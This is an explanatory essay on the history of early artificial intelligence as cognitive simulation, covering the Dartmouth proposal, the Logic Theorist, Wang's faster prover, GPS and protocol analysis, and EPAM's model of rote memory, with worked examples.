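# Early artificial intelligence as a study of the human mind, and why the field turned away from it by the 1990s

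## What it meant to treat a program as a theory of the mind

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. It took shape in the United States in the mid-1950s. Some of its founders, including Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, wrote programs and offered them as explanations of how people think. They wanted a program to reach its results by the same steps as a person, so that anyone who understood the program would understand something about the person. This practice is called cognitive simulation. Other researchers wanted a machine to do a task well, by whatever means worked. Both aims were present from the start, but by the mid-1990s most of the field judged its systems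 by performance alone.

### Behaviourism and cybernetics

Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, studied only observable stimuli and the responses that follow them. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* traces the school to John Watson, who thought the psychology of his day lacked objectivity because it studied mental activity and its contents. Watson found the method he wanted in Ivan Pavlov's experiments, in which a bell repeatedly paired with food came to cause salivation by itself. By mid-century B. F. Skinner was studying how reward makes a rat press a bar more often, and he rejected inner states as explanations altogether. Some behaviourists were less strict. Clark Hull included unobservable drives in his mathematical laws of learning, and Edward Tolman credited rats with maps of their surroundings. The school had little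 influence outside the United States. Frederic Bartlett in Britain explained distortions of memory by people's mental frameworks, and Jean Piaget in Switzerland studied how such frameworks develop.

A strict behaviourist could record that a student read a theorem and wrote down a proof ten minutes later, but behaviourist theory did not cover what the student did in between. Behaviourists had a decent reason for leaving this out. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, connected their reluctance with the struggle against vitalism, the doctrine that living things run on principles outside physics. Talk of "purpose" or "insight" seemed to bring such principles back, and behaviourists preferred to picture the brain as a passive switchboard.

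Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, made the word "purpose" respectable. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that a machine can have a purpose if it has feedback, meaning that the results of its actions return to it and correct what it does next. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and runs the heater while the room is too cold. Its behaviour is directed at a goal, and an engineer can identify every part that produces that behaviour.

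Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, treated the 1943 paper as ending, at least within AI, a dispute about mechanism and purpose that went back to Descartes. He also noted that it left much unresolved. Animals have purposes but strongly limited intelligence, so a machine can have a purpose without being intelligent. A thermostat, for example, cannot work out another way to warm the room if its heater breaks. That would require problem solving, which is finding a means one does not already have. Newell observed that cybernetic researchers did not concern themselves with problem solving. They described systems by continuously varying quantities and looked to the nervous system for inspiration.

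### The Dartmouth conjecture

In August 1955 four researchers asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded the mathematical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) brought the name "artificial intelligence" into use. It rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals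 in one summer.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) conceded that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but it said the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines. It also speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. If so, computers were a promising tool for studying thought, because they also manipulate symbols by rules.

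The word "simulate" was ambiguous. Simulating a chess player could mean playing as well as the player does, or choosing moves the way the player does. An engineer could accept the conjecture in the first sense and a psychologist in the second without either noticing that they disagreed.

Ali, Dick and colleagues, in *Histories of artificial intelligence*, count the story that AI began at the workshop among the field's "origin myths", though the workshop makes a convenient starting date. Newell had steadily aimed to use computer simulation to understand the human mind since the autumn of 1955, before the workshop met, according to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). In September 1956 he and Simon presented their first program at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At the same meeting the psychologist George Miller spoke on the limits of immediate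 memory and the linguist Noam Chomsky on grammar as a system of formal rules. Social scientists soon supported the work. The Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* records that the council set up a committee on the simulation of human thinking in October 1957, with Ford Foundation money, and that the committee ran a training institute at RAND's offices the next summer.

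### A program in place of an equation

Newell and colleagues proposed in 1958 that a program could be a theory of thinking, one that explains a piece of behaviour by generating it. They described a thinker as a control system with three parts: memories that hold symbols, elementary processes that work on those symbols, and rules that combine the processes into a whole program. Each elementary process had to be definite enough for a known physical mechanism to carry it out.

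The three men denied that this was a comparison between brains and computers, though people often take it for one. They did not claim that circuits resemble nerve cells, and they thought scientists could have written such programs even if nobody had built a computer. They wrote that a program is "no more, and no less, an analogy" to an organism's behaviour than a differential equation is to the behaviour of an electrical circuit.

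A small circuit makes the comparison concrete. Let a capacitor, which stores charge, empty itself through a resistor. If V is the voltage across the capacitor, R the resistance and C the capacitance, then

dV/dt = −V / (RC)

When a capacitor discharges through a resistor, its voltage falls at a rate proportional to the voltage that remains. If RC is one second and the capacitor starts at 10 volts, a physicist can use this equation to calculate about 3.7 volts after one second and about 1.4 after two, then check both figures with a meter. The equation is a theory of the circuit because it specifies what the circuit will do from one moment to the next, and because a conflicting meter reading would count against it. It doesn't have to look like a capacitor.

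In the same way, given the starting contents of memory and a problem, a program determines which step comes first, what that step leaves in memory, and which step follows. The sequence is usually too long to work out by hand, so the theorist runs the program on a computer to find out what the theory predicts. The theorist then compares the predicted behaviour with the behaviour of people and changes the program where the two disagree. Newell and colleagues described this part of the procedure as ordinary applied mathematics.

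In principle, the theory could predict which problems in a series a person with a given program would solve and, up to a constant factor, how long each would take. The 1958 paper did not test such predictions. It compared the Logic Theorist with people only in broad features, such as the help that both get from a well-chosen hint, and explained that psychologists had not yet collected data fine enough for more. The Logic Theorist was the first program that anyone put forward as a theory of thinking, but its makers admitted that they had built it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to any human record. Still, they firmly believed that it could succeed only by using many of the processes that people use.

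### Sufficiency, and two ways to add

The main argument of 1958, an argument from sufficiency, was that a working program shows its mechanisms are enough to produce its behaviour. If a program finds proofs, a theorist has no need to add a mysterious extra faculty to explain how proofs can be found. Psychologists had nothing comparable for difficult thinking. But mechanisms that are enough to produce a behaviour may not be the ones people use.

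Two programs can add whole numbers by different methods. The column program follows the school method. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to make 8, and prints 85. The counting program starts at 47, counts up by one 38 times, and prints 85. Both are sufficient for addition and give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so an observer could not tell from the answers alone which program works like a particular child.

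Timing the child could also help. If the sum changes to 47 + 2, the counting program needs two steps instead of 38, while the column program still deals with two columns. So if the child takes far longer over 47 + 38 than over 47 + 2, the child is more likely to be counting. The methods also lead to different mistakes. Forgetting to carry gives 75, and miscounting by one gives 84 or 86. A child who mutters "five, carry one" is using columns. This evidence rules out some methods, which right answers alone cannot do, but it doesn't prove which one the child uses, since the child may have a method that nobody has yet programmed, such as adding 40 and taking away 2.

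Newell and colleagues quoted the usual objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They called it a useful caution but replied that a sufficient mechanism is still strong evidence for a theory, especially when rival theories cannot show that their own mechanisms are sufficient. The only other fully specified way to find proofs in logic was to search through all the possibilities. They estimated that the best such program they could devise would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

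Showing that a program can find proofs is a good reply to a behaviourist, who had no working mechanism to offer. It is weaker evidence about how people think, because its force depends on a lack of competing programs, which reflected the state of programming in 1958. Once someone writes a second fast program that finds the same proofs by different steps, the ability to find them supports both programs equally, and only evidence about people can decide between them.

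### Minds and computers as symbol systems

Newell and Simon later widened the claim from single programs to intelligence in general in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The lecture was published in 1976. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into larger structures, called expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. The patterns are more than marks because expressions can designate objects and the system can interpret expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Any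 general-purpose computer comes close to fitting the definition.

Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They presented both as empirical claims that could turn out false, and compared them to the germ theory of disease, which leads doctors to look for a certain kind of cause.

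Researchers who built intelligent programs tested whether a symbol system was sufficient for intelligence, and Newell and Simon called this work artificial intelligence. Cognitive psychologists tested whether a symbol system was necessary by trying to explain human thinking as the working of one. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of rival explanations as evidence. Behaviourists had never shown that their mechanisms could account for intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and neither had the Gestalt psychologists, a German school that stressed organised wholes in perception and thought.

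If the hypothesis is true, people are symbol systems, but a particular program may still not think as people do. The column program and the counting program both manipulate symbols, and at most one of them matches a given child. A researcher could therefore accept the hypothesis and spend a career building programs without ever studying a human subject. The division of labour gave this work a scientific purpose, because every new program that succeeded at a hard task added to the evidence for sufficiency.

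### Three attitudes to human thinking

Not all early AI researchers studied human subjects. In 1983, Newell listed the disputes that had divided AI since its beginnings. One was "simulation versus engineering analysis", which he dated from 1955 and regarded as still open. Researchers on the engineering side studied the task itself and designed whatever would perform it, often pointing out that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating the flight of birds.

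The simulation side was also split. By his account, most of its members thought casual observation and introspection were enough. They watched themselves or their colleagues solve a problem, took what seemed useful, and treated people as a source of good ideas rather than detail. Only "a few", usually with strong interests or connections in psychology, thought researchers should examine experimental data on human beings.

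Newell warned his readers that he was a partisan writing from experience, and he gave no figures. On this point, though, his bias should have led him to overstate the size of the minority, since he belonged to it. Ringle came to much the same view that year in *Psychological Studies and Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that AI researchers had usually based their assumptions about thinking on intuition or introspection, and seldom on experiments. Arthur Samuel wrote and tested his celebrated checkers program of 1959 without reference to any study of human players. Patrick Winston, whose recipe for a learning program began with observing or defining some competence, described a program about the use of simile in teaching but cited no research in educational psychology. Ringle was campaigning for closer ties with psychology, which gave him a motive to stress the neglect, but readers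 can check his examples.

On these accounts, cognitive simulation can be called "dominant" in early AI only in a weak sense. Human thinking was a common source of ideas, and the few researchers who took human data seriously included two of the most honoured people in the field. But most researchers did not test their programs against such data, and even among those who favoured simulation only a few did. Newell did not estimate the relative sizes of the simulation and engineering sides. A thoroughly engineering attitude could even put a project outside AI. Newell recounts that the leaders of MACSYMA, a program that manipulated mathematical expressions for physicists and engineers, described their work as "not part of AI", although they had built on two earlier AI efforts.

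Some prominent AI researchers never judged programs by their likeness to people. McCarthy, whose name came first on the Dartmouth proposal, opened a separate line of work in 1959 by asking which logical formalisms could represent all the knowledge that intelligent behaviour requires. One can judge an answer to that question without knowing how any person reasons. Herbert Gelernter built a program that proved theorems in geometry. In a 1963 passage that Ringle quotes, he and his co-workers declined to argue over whether their machine was behaving intelligently. They added that psychologists could not help them decide, since psychologists had yet to give a satisfactory account of intelligent behaviour even in humans.

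## Proving theorems: the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to compare their program with people, and they chose formal logic for the purpose. They took their problems from *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. In a recollection quoted on the website History of Information, Simon wrote that the precise task mattered less than whether it was suitable for showing that a computer could find solutions by searching with "humanoid heuristics". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows a search but does not guarantee a solution.

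The Logic Theorist existed on paper before it ran on a machine. Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas 1955. Communications of the ACM explains that he meant they had simulated the program's operation on paper. In January 1956 Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, gave each of them a card with one component of the program, and had them carry it out together. The historian Ekaterina Babintseva told Popular Science that the Logic Theorist really emulated the intelligence of an institution, which she called "bureaucratic intelligence". Both the exercise with the cards and Simon's interest in how organisations make decisions fit her reading. But this concerns where the idea came from, and a program modelled on an organisation could still describe how one person looks for a proof.

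### Working backwards from the theorem

A proof in *Principia* is a list of expressions, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or something that follows from previous lines by a rule. The Logic Theorist had four rules. Substitution replaces every occurrence of a letter with the same expression. Replacement exchanges a connective for its definition, so that "p implies q" becomes "not-p or q", or the reverse. Detachment yields q from p and "p implies q". Chaining yields "p implies r" from "p implies q" and "q implies r". These rules determine which steps are legal, but not which are useful. Newell and colleagues compared the situation to that of a chess player who knows the legal moves and still has to find a good one in reasonable time.

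The program therefore started from the theorem it had to prove and looked for something else whose proof would be enough. It tried four methods in a fixed order:

- Substitution: find an axiom or known theorem that turns into the target through changes of letters and connectives. If there is one, the proof is complete.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and take A as the new problem.
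- Forward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b" and take "b implies c" as the new problem.
- Backward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "b implies c" and take "a implies b" as the new problem.

Suppose the target is "p implies p", and the program already has the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", so a proof of p would be enough, but this fails because p is not true in general. Forward chaining then uses "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and the search ends because that is the axiom.

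Each new problem was of the same kind as the original, so the program could apply all its methods again, producing a tree of subproblems. It kept the tree small in two ways. It computed a short description of every expression, such as how many different letters it contained, and attempted substitution only in theorems whose description matched the target's, which were about a tenth of the total. It also used the target to rule out attempts in advance. For example, comparing the first letters of "p implies (q or p)" and the target "r implies (r or r)" shows that p has to become r. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article with the same title as their 1972 book, Simon and Newell put the typical search for one of the harder proofs at about fifty branches.

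### Thirty-eight theorems and one hint

In their 1958 paper, Newell and his two colleagues described experiments they ran on JOHNNIAC, a RAND computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second. They loaded the axioms and presented the first 52 theorems of *Principia*'s second chapter in order, and the program stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. The program proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the rest took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

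They then studied theorem 2.12, "p implies not-not-p", more closely. When the program reached it in the normal order, with the earlier theorems in memory, it found a one-step proof in about ten seconds. After they erased those theorems, it found no proof. When they restored only theorem 2.03 as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

This hint was useful because it reduced the problem to a simpler one. Theorem 2.03 is "if p implies not-q, then q implies not-p". Replacing p with not-p and q with p gives "if not-p implies not-p, then p implies not-not-p". Detachment then leaves only "not-p implies not-p" to prove. This is "p implies p" with not-p in place of p, and it can be proved by chaining, as above.

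Newell and colleagues counted this sensitivity to hints and to the order of problems as evidence that the program resembled people, who also do better when they solve helpful intermediate problems first. This is weak evidence, because any theorem prover that stores and reuses its results will do better when it has useful ones, whether or not its methods resemble human ones.

The Logic Theorist took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many dead ends, but only about 15 minutes with just the axioms and theorem 2.16. The paper connected this with Abraham Luchins's experiments, in which people who had practised a roundabout method kept using it when a simple one would do. Psychologists call such a readiness to respond in one way a "set". The effect is stronger evidence of a resemblance to human thinking because nobody had designed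 the program to show it. Still, the comparison was loose, since no one had timed people on the same theorems.

The Logic Theorist's makers knew that it matched human thinking only loosely. They had not fitted it to human data or taken particular care to make its elementary processes correspond to human ones. They chose processes that were sufficient and convenient. By 1971 Simon and Newell were saying that the claim that the program explained human processes rested on "slender evidence", and they acknowledged important differences between its processes and those of people solving similar problems.

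### Wang's faster program

That left sufficiency as the main argument, which was persuasive because the only alternative was an exhaustive search that would have taken centuries. In the summer of 1958, at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, the logician Hao Wang wrote a theorem-proving program that took only seconds.

Wang published his results in 1960 in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, under the motto "220 theorems (in the propositional calculus) in three minutes". Propositional calculus is the part of logic that deals with "not", "and", "or" and "implies". His program, running on an IBM 704, proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes, all but three of which were spent reading and printing. The 52 theorems that the Logic Theorist had attempted took it less than five minutes, or less than half a minute without reading and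 printing. It proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, compared with the Logic Theorist's 12 minutes, and theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had given up on after 23 minutes, in about six seconds. The IBM 704 was faster than the Logic Theorist's computer, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

Wang's program also worked backwards, but without heuristics. It kept two lists, one of assumptions and one of conclusions, at least one of which had to hold if all the assumptions did. At each step it found the leftmost connective and removed it by a fixed rule. Theorem 2.45, "not-(P or Q) implies not-P", shows the procedure:

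1. The assumption is "not-(P or Q)" and the conclusion is "not-P".
2. A negated expression may cross to the other list if it loses its "not". The assumption crosses over, so the conclusions are now "not-P" and "P or Q", with nothing assumed.
3. "Not-P" crosses the other way. The assumption is P and the conclusion is "P or Q".
4. An "or" among the conclusions splits into its two parts. The assumption is P and the conclusions are P and Q.
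5. P is on both lists, so the theorem holds.

Every step removes a connective, so the procedure has to end. If it ends with no letter on both lists, the result is a counterexample. The program never has to choose a method, so it can't waste time on one that fails.

Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair because the approaches differed so much, but he thought it exposed "a fundamental inadequacy" in the heuristic approach. He thought it hardly fair to argue for heuristics by choosing "a particularly inefficient algorithm" to compare them with. He accepted that partial strategies would become more interesting in areas with no efficient general procedure, such as number theory.

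Wang was right to dispute the 1958 argument. His program worked in practice and used few of the processes that people use, so being able to find the proofs no longer counted in favour of the more human-looking program.

The best defence of the Logic Theorist is that it was meant to study how people prove theorems, not to prove them quickly. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt made this point to a mailing list of logicians in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (Pratt, 2011). He said that Wang was looking for algorithms and could choose convenient axioms, whereas Newell and Simon were asking how people might solve the problems that Whitehead and Russell had set themselves, and so had to keep the same axioms. His example was theorem 2.85, which says that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p holds or q implies r. Anyone can confirm it by checking the cases where p is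 true and where p is false, but Whitehead and Russell took six steps to derive it. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper that presented the Logic Theorist's own proof, and accounts of the reason conflict. Pratt suspected that few of the journal's readers cared how people solve such elementary problems.

Pratt successfully defends the project but gives up the argument from sufficiency. If the project studies how people reason, critics should ask whether people use heuristics at all and, if so, whether they use these ones. Pratt raised both questions himself, and only observations of people can answer them.

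Wang hoped instead that his line of research would lead to proofs of difficult new theorems, and to mechanical checks of new mathematics comparable to debugging a program. In 2026 mathematicians find many hard proofs with the help of large neural networks, and software such as Lean checks every step, regardless of whether the network reasons as a person does.

### GPS and the table of connections

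Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), drew much more directly on observations of people. It used means-ends analysis, in which it found a difference between the present state and the goal, then chose an action known to reduce it. If something blocked that action, the obstacle became the next difference to remove. The three illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The parent needs to cover the distance to the school and can do so by car. The car will not start without a new battery, so the parent turns to a repair shop, which has batteries.

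GPS worked with three types of goal:

- Transform one object into another. GPS compares the two, and if they differ it sets the goal of reducing the difference.
- Reduce a difference. GPS looks for an operator, meaning a permitted action, that affects this kind of difference, and sets the goal of applying it.
- Apply an operator to an object. If the object does not yet have the form that the operator requires, GPS sets the goal of reducing that difference first.

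GPS linked differences to operators through a table of connections. Each row was a kind of difference, each column was an operator, and a mark meant that the operator could affect that difference. The table held the knowledge of a particular subject, while the procedures for handling goals stayed the same across subjects, which is why the program's makers called it general. GPS also ranked differences by difficulty and rejected a subgoal that looked harder than the goal it served. Means-ends analysis was also useful outside psychology, for example in STRIPS, a program that planned a robot's actions.

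### One student, one problem

By 1958 Newell and colleagues were repeating experiments in which O. K. Moore and Scarvia Anderson had given people problems in logic. They asked their subjects to think aloud. A transcript of what a subject says is called a protocol. They told psychologists who distrusted introspection that thinking aloud is as much behaviour as circling an answer on a test. The subject reports on the problem while working on it and is not asked for a theory of how the mind works.

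Newell and Simon set one such protocol beside a trace of GPS in a 1961 paper, *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*. The subject, a student, had a list of twelve rules for rewriting expressions and could treat the whole task as a game with symbols. He had to turn

(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)

into

not(not-Q and P).

He named the rule he wanted, and the experimenter wrote down the result. Three of the rules matter for the part of the session that the paper examined. A, B and C can stand for any expression.

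| Rule | What it permits | Differences it can reduce here |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | exchange "A implies B" and "not-A or B" | wrong connective, wrong sign |
| 7 | exchange "(A or B) and (A or C)" and "A or (B and C)" | too many occurrences of a letter |
| 8 | from "A and B", keep only A or only B | an unwanted letter |

The starting expression contains R and the target does not, so GPS began with the goal of removing R. The two records then continue as follows.

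| Stage | GPS | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 8 | keeps the left half, finds Q missing and rejects the result; then keeps the right half, finds P missing and rejects that | proposes rule 8, then drops it because he would lose either Q or P |
| Rule 6 | sets the goal of applying rule 7, which needs "or" in both halves; applies rule 6 to the left half, then to the right | looks for a way to remove both implications; applies rule 6 to both halves and plans to try rule 7 |
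| The expression is now (not-R or not-P) and (R or Q) | finds that R has the wrong sign for rule 7; applies rule 6 to the right half | notices that one R needs a "not"; decides that the right half should have stayed as it was |
| The expression is now (not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q) | finds that "implies" blocks rule 7; runs out of things to try | starts to apply rule 7, notices the "implies", scans the rules and says he is lost |

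The student and GPS took up the same rules in nearly the same order and met the same obstacles. Both also gave up rule 8 because each half of the expression lacked one of the target's letters. This was a mistake, since the game allowed a player to keep both results of rule 8 as separate lines, and a solution starts there. "R implies not-P" turns around into "P implies not-R", which chains with "not-R implies Q" to give "P implies Q", the target in another form. A shared mistake is better evidence that the two reasoned alike than a shared correct step, because any competent solver can be forced to take a correct step to solve the problem.

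The GPS trace also differs from the student's remarks in four places. At the start the student said that the expression looked too complicated to work with, and nothing in the trace corresponds to that. He dismissed both forms of rule 8 in one remark, whereas GPS took a separate cycle for each. He applied rule 6 to both halves together, and GPS did them one at a time. He also spoke of removing the implications before he mentioned rule 7, while GPS first tried to apply rule 7 and then detected that the implications prevented this. The student may have thought more than he said, or in a different order, which would explain all four differences. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have gone through both cases of rule 8 silently and reported them together.

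Unspoken steps cannot explain the student's correction. "I should have used rule 6 on only the left-hand side", he said, and he had the experimenter go back and do it that way. Both he and GPS had found that rule 6 would change the sign of R. GPS applied the rule to the current expression as one more step forward, whereas the student returned to an earlier decision, judged it wrong and revised it. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to this, and suggested that he saw the reverse use of rule 6 as undoing the earlier one. This was the most serious mismatch because he reported a process that GPS lacked. Comparing only the expressions would miss it, because both routes led to the same one.

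### What counts as part of the theory

Newell and Simon gave two reasons for caution about their comparison. They had only one subject working on one problem, and they could adjust many features of the program to make it fit, such as the order of the rules, the ranking of the differences or the tests for rejecting a subgoal. A good fit to a short protocol might therefore show little more than that they had adjusted the program enough. A fair test would fit the program to one protocol and then compare it, unchanged, with another.

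A program also contains much that has nothing to do with psychology but that the computer needs in order to run it. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda (1967) observed in *Problems of computer simulation* that it is often hard to separate these technical parts from the parts that belong to the theory. He thought that researchers too seldom discussed such problems, including how to validate a program's output.

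GPS's handling of rule 8 is an example. If the two cycles are part of the theory, people should consider the two halves in turn, and the student's single remark is evidence against the theory. If the cycles are only a convenient way to write the program, the remark does not matter. The code alone does not show which is true, and a theorist who decides after reading the protocol can explain away almost any mismatch. The same doubt applies to timing, since a program may spend much of its running time on bookkeeping that no one attributes to the mind.

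Simon and Newell valued programs because a program will not run unless every step is specified, so a theory written as a program cannot depend on an unexplained mental faculty. They were right about that, but Frijda's objection still stands, because a program that specifies every step also includes details its author does not mean as claims about people.

### Wider evidence in *Human Problem Solving*

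In their 1972 book, Newell and Simon answered part of this by adding subjects and tasks, and by turning the informal comparison of 1961 into a procedure. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes it in four steps. The researcher first works out the person's problem space, which consists of the goal, the actions the person considers, and how he or she represents the problem. The researcher then translates the protocol, remark by remark, into a path through that space. Next, the researcher looks for what the situations had in common whenever the person chose a given action, and writes a rule that calls for that action in such situations. Finally, the researcher runs the set of rules, known as a production system, as a program and compares its path with the person's.

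The last step is not a fully independent test, because the rules come from the same protocol they have to reproduce. Researchers therefore also compared the number of rules with the number of situations in the record, and asked what share of the person's steps the rules covered. Five rules that account for a hundred steps explain more than a hundred rules, which would only restate the record. Translating remarks into steps also required judgment. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that the method was still "an informal art". They were writing a program to do the analysis by fixed rules, partly to make it faster and more objective.

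One of the book's tasks was a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D is 5.

There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Trying them all at five a minute would take about fifty days without a break, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less by working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the column where O plus E gives O again, E has to be 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. Steps like these settle every letter except N, B and O without guessing. Simon and Newell reported that their subjects found the digits in roughly the order this method predicts.

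But the puzzle itself determines much of that order, so any careful solver that took one step at a time would produce something like it. Simon and Newell themselves concluded that, because people adapt to their tasks, their behaviour is evidence of a great deal about the task and only a little about the mind. About the mind, they inferred only that people work on one thing at a time, hold a few symbols in short-term memory, and need five to ten seconds to store a symbol permanently.

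Such limits are easier to see when people use a method that is not the best one available. Chess, for which Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program in the 1950s, is an example. A program that keeps a list of promising positions and switches among them appears to search more efficiently than human players do. Players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, then go back to the position on the board and start on another line. Simon and Newell argued that players search this way because their short-term memory is too small to hold the list.

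Means-ends analysis had been the core of the theory for a decade, but it lost that place when data from more tasks showed it to be a special case of a broader process, in which people use whatever information a problem offers to decide where to search next. The new account covered more behaviour than GPS had, but it was less definite because it did not specify in advance which information a person would use.

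Critics complained that the theory had been tested in detail on only three tasks (chess, logic and letter puzzles), all of them highly structured. They also objected that it began too late, after the person had found a way to represent the problem. Simon and Newell showed how much the representation can matter with the example of a tennis club that holds a knockout tournament for 109 players and wants to know the fewest matches it needs. Comparing possible draws leads to a hopeless search, but the answer is plainly 108 once someone notices that each match eliminates exactly one player. Simon and Newell had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people arrive at one representation or the other. But they rejected the suggestion that finding a representation is the only hard part, since people who have solved one chess problem or letter puzzle still find the next one hard.

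Newell and Simon's approach dominated research on problem solving until the early 1990s, according to Ohlsson, who had trained in it at Carnegie-Mellon University. He gives two reasons for its decline. Researchers had no systematic way to combine analyses of individual people into a general result, so the 1961 worry about a single subject persisted in another form. The strategies they inferred from protocols also differed from task to task, so the general strategies Newell and Simon had hoped for did not appear.

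## Memory: EPAM and semantic networks

The fit between GPS and a student's transcript depended partly on how Newell and Simon read the student's remarks. Research on memory offered data that needed less interpretation. Since the 1880s psychologists had asked people to memorise lists of nonsense syllables, such as KIR, and had counted the errors and trials. By the 1960s they were also timing people's answers to simple questions to within a fraction of a second.

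One step in Simon and Newell's research strategy was to check the parts of their problem-solving programs against data on rote learning, immediate recall and other simple tasks that psychologists commonly studied. They did a little of this in 1956 and much more between 1958 and 1961. Rote learning suited the purpose because it strains memory enough for researchers to measure the limits of memory.

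Edward Feigenbaum, a doctoral student of Simon's at Carnegie, wrote EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), a program that memorised nonsense syllables. History of Information's *Edward Feigenbaum Programs One of the First Computer Models* dates his RAND report to October 1959, his thesis to 1960 and what may have been his first publication on EPAM to May 1961.

A computer can store a list of syllables perfectly, so correct answers alone could not show that EPAM worked like human memory. The University at Buffalo's course notes *EPAM* (2002) list three standards for a program of this type. It can be perfect, it can give the right answers that a person gives, or it can reproduce both a person's right and wrong answers, including forgetting. EPAM falls under the third standard, so it would have failed as a theory of memory if it had never made mistakes.

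### A tree that loses its way

EPAM learned by growing what Chess Programming Wiki describes as a tree-like structure in long-term memory. At each branching point, a test checked some feature of an item, such as a letter, and the result determined which branch the item followed. Feigenbaum called the structure a discrimination net.

A small tree shows how it worked. In one standard task a learner sees a syllable and has to answer with its partner. Suppose the partner of KIR is BAX. A simplified EPAM needs only one test to tell the two apart:

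```
First letter B?
   yes: BAX
   no:  KIR   (answer: B _ _)
```

When KIR appears, the program sorts it down the "no" branch and finds an incomplete note of the answer, "B _ _". The note contains only as much of the answer as the program needed, at the time of learning, to find the rest. The program sorts the note through the same tree, arrives at BAX and gives that as its answer.

A later pair now introduces BOJ. Because BOJ begins with B, the program sorts it to the place where BAX is. It compares the two, finds that they end differently, and adds a test:

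```
First letter B?
   yes: Last letter X?
           yes: BAX
           no:  BOJ
   no:  KIR   (answer: B _ _)
```

When KIR appears again, the program still finds the note "B _ _". It passes the first test, but the second needs a last letter, which the note lacks. Nothing now directs the program to BAX, and it may answer BOJ. It has forgotten the pair without erasing anything, and it would still recognise BAX if shown it. After a correction, the program adds the X to its note and answers correctly until that part of the tree grows again.

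### Which effects EPAM reproduced

Several facts that psychologists already knew about rote learning follow from this mechanism. Learning a second list makes people worse at recalling the first, an effect called interference. People confuse similar items, as the program does when it sorts BOJ to the place of BAX. They also get an item right, then wrong, then right again. The program produces all these effects because its tree grows only when it has to and its notes contain only what is needed at the time. Feigenbaum did not write a separate rule for each effect, which makes them better evidence than a fit obtained by adjusting one feature of a program for each feature of the data.

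Most of this agreement was qualitative, however. The program forgot in the same circumstances as people, but that does not establish that it forgot as often or as fast. The tree also does not explain why anyone would forget just because time had passed.

The numbers were better for the serial position effect, which is that people learn the beginning and end of a list sooner than the middle. Feigenbaum and Simon explained it in 1962 by the order in which a learner takes up the items. They assumed that each new item needs a fixed amount of time, that the learner can work on only one at a time, and that the learner starts from the ends, which are easy to find, and works inward. A simplified version for six syllables, with one syllable learned per trial, gives these figures:

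| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 6th | 4th | 2nd |
| Errors before it is learned | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
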